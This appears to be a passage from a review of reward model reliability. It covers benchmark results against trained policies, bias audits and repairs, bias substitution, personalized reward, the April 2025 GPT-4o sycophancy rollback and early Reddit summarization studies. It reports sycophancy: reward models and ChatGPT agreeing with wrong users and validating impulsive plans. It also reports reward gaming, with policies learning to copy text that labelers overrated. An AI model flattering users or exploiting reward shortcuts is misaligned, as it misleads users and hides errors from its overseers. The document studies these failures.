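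Best-of-n sampling ignores distances between rewards, which may be one reason benchmark scores predict its results much better. The spread of rewards also depends on which model's answers the reward model scores, so a reward model that trains one policy well can train another poorly. This could explain the mismatched runs, although Malik and colleagues did not test it there. Late overoptimization is a less natural explanation, because an early checkpoint would then have looked good, but the best checkpoint of the worst run was only 0.4 points above the start. Reward models also tend to favor text from their own model line. In a separate comparison on 977 prompts, they ranked such answers slightly higher than other reward models did.

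Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train their own version, starting from the model they intend to improve. In recursive reward modeling, a reward model that worked for one agent may therefore need replacing when the next agent comes from a different line of models, even if the reward model's accuracy is unchanged.

### What the audits of 2026 found

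Accuracy can also hide systematic preferences unrelated to quality. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one that Malik and colleagues trained, and an older, weaker one built on the DeBERTa network. They changed one feature of an answer at a time and measured how the score changed.

The test for length bias used grade-school math problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the right answer that ran to 477 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer each right answer to the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa showed the familiar bias toward padding. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

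All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. In a related test, the team labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label scored best. Ideally, high confidence would score best on questions the reward model can answer, and low confidence on the rest. The strongest correlation between the best-scoring label and the model's ability to answer was 0.35.

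To measure agreement with the user, the researchers took questions that each reward model got right on its own and added the user's suggested answer to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a correct user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
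| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

The reward model in the first row leads RewardBench 2. On nearly a third of the questions it could answer, a wrong suggestion from the user made it prefer the wrong answer. These questions have definite answers, so the figures may understate or overstate the problem in conversations about opinions or plans, where nobody can look up who is right.

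Familiar style had the smallest effect. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a given language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. For some pairs of reward model and language model, they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4–16%. Moving the right answer among four option positions also changed results by 2 to 28%.

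### Which repairs worked

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity inside the network. They then replaced h with

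h − α (p · h) p

which at α = 1 removes everything that lies along p. If the final score is a weighted sum of h, this amounts to a penalty or bonus in proportion to how verbose the network itself takes the answer to be.

The method worked for length and expressions of doubt, and in three of the five models it also worked for position. It raised the confidence correlation of Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but at a strength of α = 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.01. For both Llama-based models, even α = 1 made the correlation worse, so the right strength differs between reward models.

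The method failed for agreement with the user. Every version that reduced agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with correct ones or did other damage. This makes sense because agreeing is the right response when the user is right, and the network appears to represent agreement and correctness together. The researchers also class familiar style as resistant to the method, since it comes from many sources that vary with the prompt.

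None of the successful repairs changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 much. The five models averaged 70.1% before repair, 69.3% after the length repair, and 70.1% after the repair for bias against doubt. Fein and colleagues present this as evidence that their method does no harm. It also means that a reward model can strongly penalize answers that express doubt, or mostly stop doing so, without a visible change in its benchmark score.

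Simpler corrections often reverse a bias instead of removing it. Shinoda and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model that identified the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per character changed these rates to 93.5% and 85.1%, a reasonable trade. A more elaborate method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on items where the plainer answer was right, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on items where the more stylish answer was right.

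Their own method finds the neurons whose activity follows length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and fixes them at their median values. This edits less than 2% of the network. The method largely avoids such trade-offs, though partly because it changes so little. For the same reward model, the two figures for length became 95.3% and 78.0%. Chat models trained on the edited reward model's choices improved by one or two points against GPT-4 Turbo.

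Other teams intervene during training. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict a feature of the two answers, such as their relative length, from the reward model's internal state, and penalizes the reward model when the prediction is correct. The method can detect relationships that no single direction in the internal state describes, and it targets sycophancy as well as length and format.

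### Bias substitution

Correcting a bias in the reward can make the policy worse even when the correction works. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias often pushes the policy toward another bias that remains in the reward model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, against the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of output, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The figures below compare the runs at λ = 0 with those at λ = 8.

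| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy did not change from before training, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The mechanism is less certain. The rise in confidence is small compared with the drop in accuracy, and some of that drop may have occurred because the answers had become too short.

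An idealized example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the length and confidence of a policy's answers each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward model gives weight w to length and 0.5 to confidence. If both features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has strength 1, optimization shifts average length by w − 0.25 and average confidence by 0.5 − 0.5w.

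| Weight on length, w | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1.25 | 1.0 |

At first, the reward for length holds confidence down because longer answers contain more hedging. Removing that reward lets the reward for confidence take effect, and penalizing length raises confidence further, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the policy's answers, confidence would rise by 0.5 in all three rows and the length correction would have no side effect.

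The outcome thus depends on the policy's own answers, which a fixed benchmark does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward model, correction and benchmark data give four different results: a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a substitution that does not improve quality, and an overcorrection. An evaluator cannot tell these results apart using any score computed from the benchmark answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. They can do so by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction, if they measure true quality and every unwanted feature that might have changed.

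They also retested the method that fits a curve of reward against length. Across a whole set of general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now penalized length, three of them more strongly than they had favored or penalized it before. Suppose, for example, that answers of 100 and 200 words to an easy prompt both score 1, and answers of 400 and 500 words to a hard one both score 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four points rises by 0.009 per word. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.9 points below the shorter one. Only comparisons within a prompt affect a policy's training, so the correction introduces a bias against length.

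Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward model biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean improvement. Twelve showed better policies but did not track other biases that might have grown. The standard is demanding because nobody can list every feature a policy might exploit, and they concede that a passing result covers only the features measured. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy with two different starting policies.

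It is still unclear how far substitution spreads. In the training runs above, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy. It might have been expected to increase it, because in 14,375 answers by eight chat models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. So far, substitution has been demonstrated directly only with one small policy, one reward model and one kind of penalty.

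### When users want different things

Even an unbiased reward model has to give each answer a single score, but users may want different answers. A policy trained on that score with a weak KL penalty almost never produces the answer that a minority prefers, even a large minority. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of the split more precise.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models match individual users' wishes. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, and the first answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. On accuracy, relevance and helpfulness,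 the first answers averaged at least 4.9 and the second between 4.3 and 4.7.

The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 chose the intended answer 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject. The best result for any reward model in any subject was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. The models saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. Some of their success probably comes from the small difference in general quality between the answers and from preferences that most people share. The scores therefore measure how well general taste predicts a particular person's preferences, not how well a reward model could predict them if it had information about that person.

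Giving the reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues instead trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of what the user probably wanted, and gave the reward model that list along with the question. This brought accuracy back to the original level and often above it. A developer could therefore use one reward model with a different list for each user, though errors in the list would lead to errors in the reward.

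The researchers also claim that their benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies better than two earlier personal benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, across only six reward models. With so few models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant by the usual test. Thousands of test questions make each model's measured accuracy precise, but the correlation is still computed from six models.

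### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. It can check a calculation or go through a list of requirements before it decides, and people can read its reasons. Even so, the leader on RewardBench 2 is an ordinary reward model that outputs one number. It scores higher overall than much larger language models acting as judges. The judges do better in some domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of the leader in math, though 18 behind in focus. When Malik and colleagues asked such judges to rate answers one at a time from 1 to 10, they often gave several answers the same rating, which would give a policy little to learn from.

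The training of generative reward models has a weakness that follows from the format. Developers usually reward the model when its verdict matches the human choice. With two options, a verdict is right half the time by luck, so training also reinforces bad critiques that happen to end in the right place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to correct this with 12,000 comparisons for which people had explained their choices, and another 48,000 with only a verdict. A second model learned from the explanations to write a rubric for each comparison, meaning a list of points that a sound critique should cover. It then checked the critique against the list. If m points are correct, u missing and e wrong, the critique earns

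2m / (2m + u + 2e)

on top of the reward for the verdict, and only if the verdict is right. With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, this comes to 0.67.

The rubrics improved both verdicts and critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was as follows.

| Starting model | Untrained | Trained on verdicts | Trained with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.1 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

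For Gemma, Li and colleagues also counted correct verdicts whose critiques shared no more than half of their main arguments with the human explanation. These made up 26% of correct verdicts without the reward for covering the rubric and 17% with it. GPT-5.5 did the counting, and another language model had turned the human explanations into the rubrics used as examples, so both steps depend on how well a language model interprets the human explanations.

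Both models remain far below the best ordinary reward model, which scores 84.1, and so does the strongest open generative model in the same comparison, at 72.7. The evidence from trained policies is more favorable. Li and colleagues trained a small chat model for 100 steps against each version of the Gemma judge. Training against the judge that had learned only from verdicts lowered the policy's score on a test of exact instruction-following from 84.8 to 83.7, while training against the judge that had learned with rubrics raised it to 87.1. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the first judge and to 21.4 with the second. A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether a policy would eventually learn to write answers that only appear to satisfy the rubric.

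## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, at the time the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot markedly sycophantic, favoring what users wanted to hear over what was accurate or useful. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so this was a far larger trial of a reward signal than any of the experiments above. It is also less well documented, and the main public sources are two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

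### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

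Late on Sunday, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

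### A new reward among several

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the trained model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

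The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI often tests such adjustments separately before combining them. An invented example shows how changes can be nearly harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to correct a mistaken user or to agree, and correcting earns 0.5 points more reward than agreeing. Each of three changes cuts this difference by 0.2. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy behaves as follows.

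| Changes adopted | Lead of correcting over agreeing | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.3 | 5% |
| Two | 0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

A team that tested each change alone would find agreement in 5% of cases and might not think this worth stopping for.

### Why the checks did not stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations. It also runs safety evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives the model to a small number of users in A/B tests.

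The offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. None specifically tracked sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the Model Spec and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.

The A/B tests were favorable too. These tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people use the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

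Only the expert testers had doubts. According to OpenAI, some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, but the employees' account suggests that the company knew more about the problem.

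OpenAI then followed the good A/B test results over its testers' unease, which they could not quantify, and later called this the wrong decision. The results deserved less weight because the A/B test measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. The testers were less likely to make this mistake because they were judging the model against the Model Spec.

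### Immediate approval as the wrong target

By OpenAI's account, the update pleased real users more in A/B tests. This makes it less likely that the policy was exploiting errors in a model of user feedback, as the Atari agents exploited their frozen reward models, because a policy that had only learned to exploit such errors should have pleased real users less. The reward signal may instead have predicted approval correctly, with approval being the wrong thing to pursue. That would be a failure in the third sense of reliability, whether people's choices match what they would want on reflection.

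People can rate an answer within seconds of reading it, before they know whether a business plan it praised will fail. A single compliment is also pleasant, even if constant compliments become tiresome. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better, were more willing to use sycophantic models again, and considered those models less biased. Wen and colleagues (2024) found more generally that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

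How much this counts against the base case of recursive reward modeling is debatable. Leike and colleagues meant to start with tasks that people can judge unaided, and someone who asks whether to quit a job can't judge the advice when they get it. But users can rate a recipe and marriage advice with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a developer who trains on these ratings has to work out which ones came from people who could judge the response.

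Sycophancy would also be an especially bad fault in a helper. Suppose a user wrongly likes a plan and asks A₁ to look for weaknesses, but A₁ has learned to please. A₁ endorses the plan, the user becomes more confident in the wrong verdict, and that verdict becomes training data for the next reward model. This raises a in the error model given earlier.

OpenAI knows at first hand that it added the feedback signal, had no launch test for sycophancy, and overrode its testers, but it was more tentative about the cause of the sycophancy and called its explanation an early assessment. It published no results from retraining the model without the new signal, which would be the obvious test, and it did not release the weights on the signals, the feedback data or the A/B figures. Employees told the Times that internal teams had blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to conversations that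 users liked, which supports the explanation but adds no data. If the March version was already sycophantic, a signal introduced in April can explain only the increase in sycophancy. The claim that the signal predicted approval correctly is an inference from the A/B results.

### The preference for agreement in human data

Researchers had found signs of such a preference before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of chat answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. People had already chosen between the answers in each pair for Anthropic, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to predict those choices from the features. It correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.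 Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

In a second experiment, the team compared possible replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, whereas a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up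 may be judging a reply to their own.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

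Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases agreement and when it reduces it. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and divide the starting model's answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. If a share p of the answers agree, then the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β agrees with a share p′, where

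p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] · [m₁ / m₀]

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under gentle optimization, this condition becomes that agreeing answers have the higher average score, and we then say the reward tilts toward agreement.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. The policy then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. If the starting model hardly ever agrees, the policy will agree less often, but the increase can still be large. From a starting share of 0.1%, agreement would reach 13% at β = 0.1.

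The average tilt can also predict the wrong direction of change when optimization is strong. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3, so corrections have the higher average. If agreement starts at 50%, it falls to 45% at β = 2. Under the stronger optimization at β = 0.5, it rises to 85% because the few agreeing answers that score 3 become much more likely.

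The researchers tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting replies by instructing the same model to be accurate. They then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and close to the 31% that Fein and colleagues found with a different measure for a much stronger reward model.

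The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-n sampling to another chat model. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and fell on the others. For instance, if 10% of a model's answers agree with the user and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, best-of-n sampling selects an agreeing answer 81% of the time at n = 16. An average over all prompts would partly hide both changes, which may be one reason Sharma and colleagues' results looked mixed.

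The reward models' measured preference for agreement may partly be a preference for an encouraging tone. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for tone or length.

### Weak preferences and whose opinion counts

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, since people who hold a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. They did not test this, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, offers some evidence. It used a language model to grade how far answers in three sets of human comparisons went along with the user's claims. The gap in the table is how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

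| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, while the other two datasets come from recruited annotators. Chatbot Arena's large gap in the last column therefore fits the suspicion, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

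Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasize that the overall preference is weak. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. They take this as evidence against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

But a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the policy. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs, excluding ties. If a reward model learned this as a general preference for agreement, it would score the more agreeable answer about 0.36 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would agree 97% of the time if the initial policy agreed half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that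 agreement is rewarded.

In theory, a small correction would prevent this. Shapira and colleagues prove that subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of agreeing answers, when that amount is positive, stops optimization from increasing agreement on a prompt while changing the policy as little as possible. To apply the correction, the developer must detect agreement and know that the user is wrong. The researchers did not test it in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit errors in the detector.

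### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first post, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs ratings.

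For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made the score part of the training reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast version were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The comparison is with GPT-4o after the rollback, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update.

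These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a policy trained against one sycophancy score should do well on a similar one. If the training and test graders miss the same subtle flattery, the figures overstate the improvement. Replacing users' ratings with a model's judgment doesn't remove the problem either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with automated judges, instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. They also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in ChatGPT, where memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

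Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. So the company was still under pressure to favor the kind of metric that had supported the April update.

Outside tests have mostly been encouraging. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An October 2026 Digital Trends article, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, describes two later studies. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired,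 and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

These studies concern mental health and delusions, and there is much less independent evidence about everyday flattery. A journalist ran five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. ChatGPT agreed only in part when told that social media had made people happier. It began with "Broadly, yes" when told in a new conversation that social media had made people lonelier, and then qualified its answer. We can't tell whether that shift was sycophancy without knowing which view the evidence favors.

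## Summaries of Reddit posts and of whole books, 2020–2021

A summary of a short Reddit post is much easier to judge than advice, which ChatGPT users rated before they could know how it would turn out. A labeler can read the post in a minute or two, and a researcher can check the labeler's verdict by doing the same task. Between 2019 and 2021, overlapping teams at OpenAI trained reward models on such summaries and then applied the method recursively to whole novels.

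### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on up to 60,000 human labels for each of two datasets. The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, and the other contains CNN and Daily Mail articles with highlights from the news sites. For each label, a labeler chose the best of four summaries.

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of articles. The policy had learned to do much the same thing, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

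Copying did keep most of the policy's summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 made only claims that the text supported. A policy that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying. The reward model may have learned little except that copied text is good. The policy seemed to choose sensibly what to copy, since it almost never reused a greeting at the start of a post, but the original GPT-2 skipped greetings too.

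Two of the researchers answered 100 of the labelers' questions themselves to measure the mismatch. On Reddit posts, the two researchers chose the same summary 61% of the time, two labelers 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler only 38% of the time. Labelers may therefore have agreed more with one another than with the researchers, as they would if many of them used the same shortcut, but the sample is too small to be sure.

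### What closer contact with labelers changed

Stiennon and colleagues slowed the pace of labeling and spent much more time with the labelers. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labelers before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training, in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. These labelers could then ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or by video call.

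Labelers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would overlook. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and dismiss the weakest workers.

Labelers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the two studies' agreement rates are not directly comparable. The last column of the table corrects for this with the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

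| Who agreed with whom | Year | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and researcher | 2019 | 61% | 48% |
| Researcher and labeler | 2019 | 38% | 17% |
| Researcher and researcher | 2020 | 73% | 46% |
| Researcher and labeler | 2020 | 77% | 54% |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally often in both studies, so the task was probably about as ambiguous as before. Labelers' agreement with researchers rose from about a third of that level to roughly the same level. The contact may not explain all of the improvement, since the slower pace also made quality control easier and the summaries compared in 2020 came from a better model. The 77% figure also comes from one kind of comparison, and across the whole training set labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

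Cleaning the data afterward could not replace training the labelers. Removing choices the labelers were unsure of made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out workers who often disagreed with the researchers did not help. Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

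At 6.7 billion parameters, the new policy copied slightly less from the posts than the model it started from, which had learned only from human-written summaries. In the new policy's summaries, 46% of adjacent word pairs matched the post in order, compared with 49% for the starting model.

The team did not train on news, because simple copying already works well there. Labelers still rated the first three sentences of an article above the site's highlights, and this time the researchers investigated why. Labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences in 20 of 143 comparisons. In 13 of these 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article. Some of the apparent mislabeling in 2019 was therefore probably accurate judgment of poor reference summaries. But this does not explain the 2019 results on Reddit posts, where the 2020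 labelers gave simple copying low ratings.

### How well the reward model predicted people

The final reward model was trained on 64,832 comparisons. The table shows how often its 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries from the same model was better, how often two labelers agreed, and how often a labeler chose the longer summary. "Supervised" models were trained only on human-written summaries.

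| Source of both summaries | Reward model and labeler | Two labelers | Longer one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion | 70.8% | 68.6% | 54.4% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| Policy trained on the reward model, 6.7 billion | 62.3% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Supervised news model, 6.7 billion | 66.5% | 66.9% | 62.4% |

In every row, the reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. On the first kind of pair, it also agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, as often as the labelers did. Its agreement with the researchers is stronger evidence than its agreement with the labelers, because it might have learned the labelers' shortcuts.

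Accuracy fell to 62% on summaries from the trained policy, the kind that a reward model has to judge during further training. Labelers also agreed less often about these summaries, though the estimate of their agreement is uncertain by about six points. The most likely explanation is that the policy's summaries are more similar in quality, so most comparisons are close.

In the last row, a reward model trained only on Reddit summaries judged news summaries about as well as a labeler. But always choosing the longer summary would have matched labelers' choices 62.4% of the time, so the model may have done well largely by favoring longer summaries.

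Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's held-out accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, a gain of five points would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues also looked for specific weaknesses in the reward model. They asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then measured how often the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit made a summary longer, the model preferred it 89% of the time, as often as people did. When the edit made it shorter, the model preferred it only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The model almost always preferred a summary to a version with people's roles swapped, but it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

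For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, adding an irrelevant "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised a smaller reward model's score about two-thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and many of the posters were presumably asking for advice. The larger reward model usually scored the original summary higher.

### Better summaries on Reddit and on news

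Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. The posters' summaries are a fairly weak baseline, since labelers gave only 23% of them the top score of 7, compared with 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries.

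The researchers then tried the same policies on news articles without any further training. Labelers scored the results from 1 to 7.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on news highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| The site's own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
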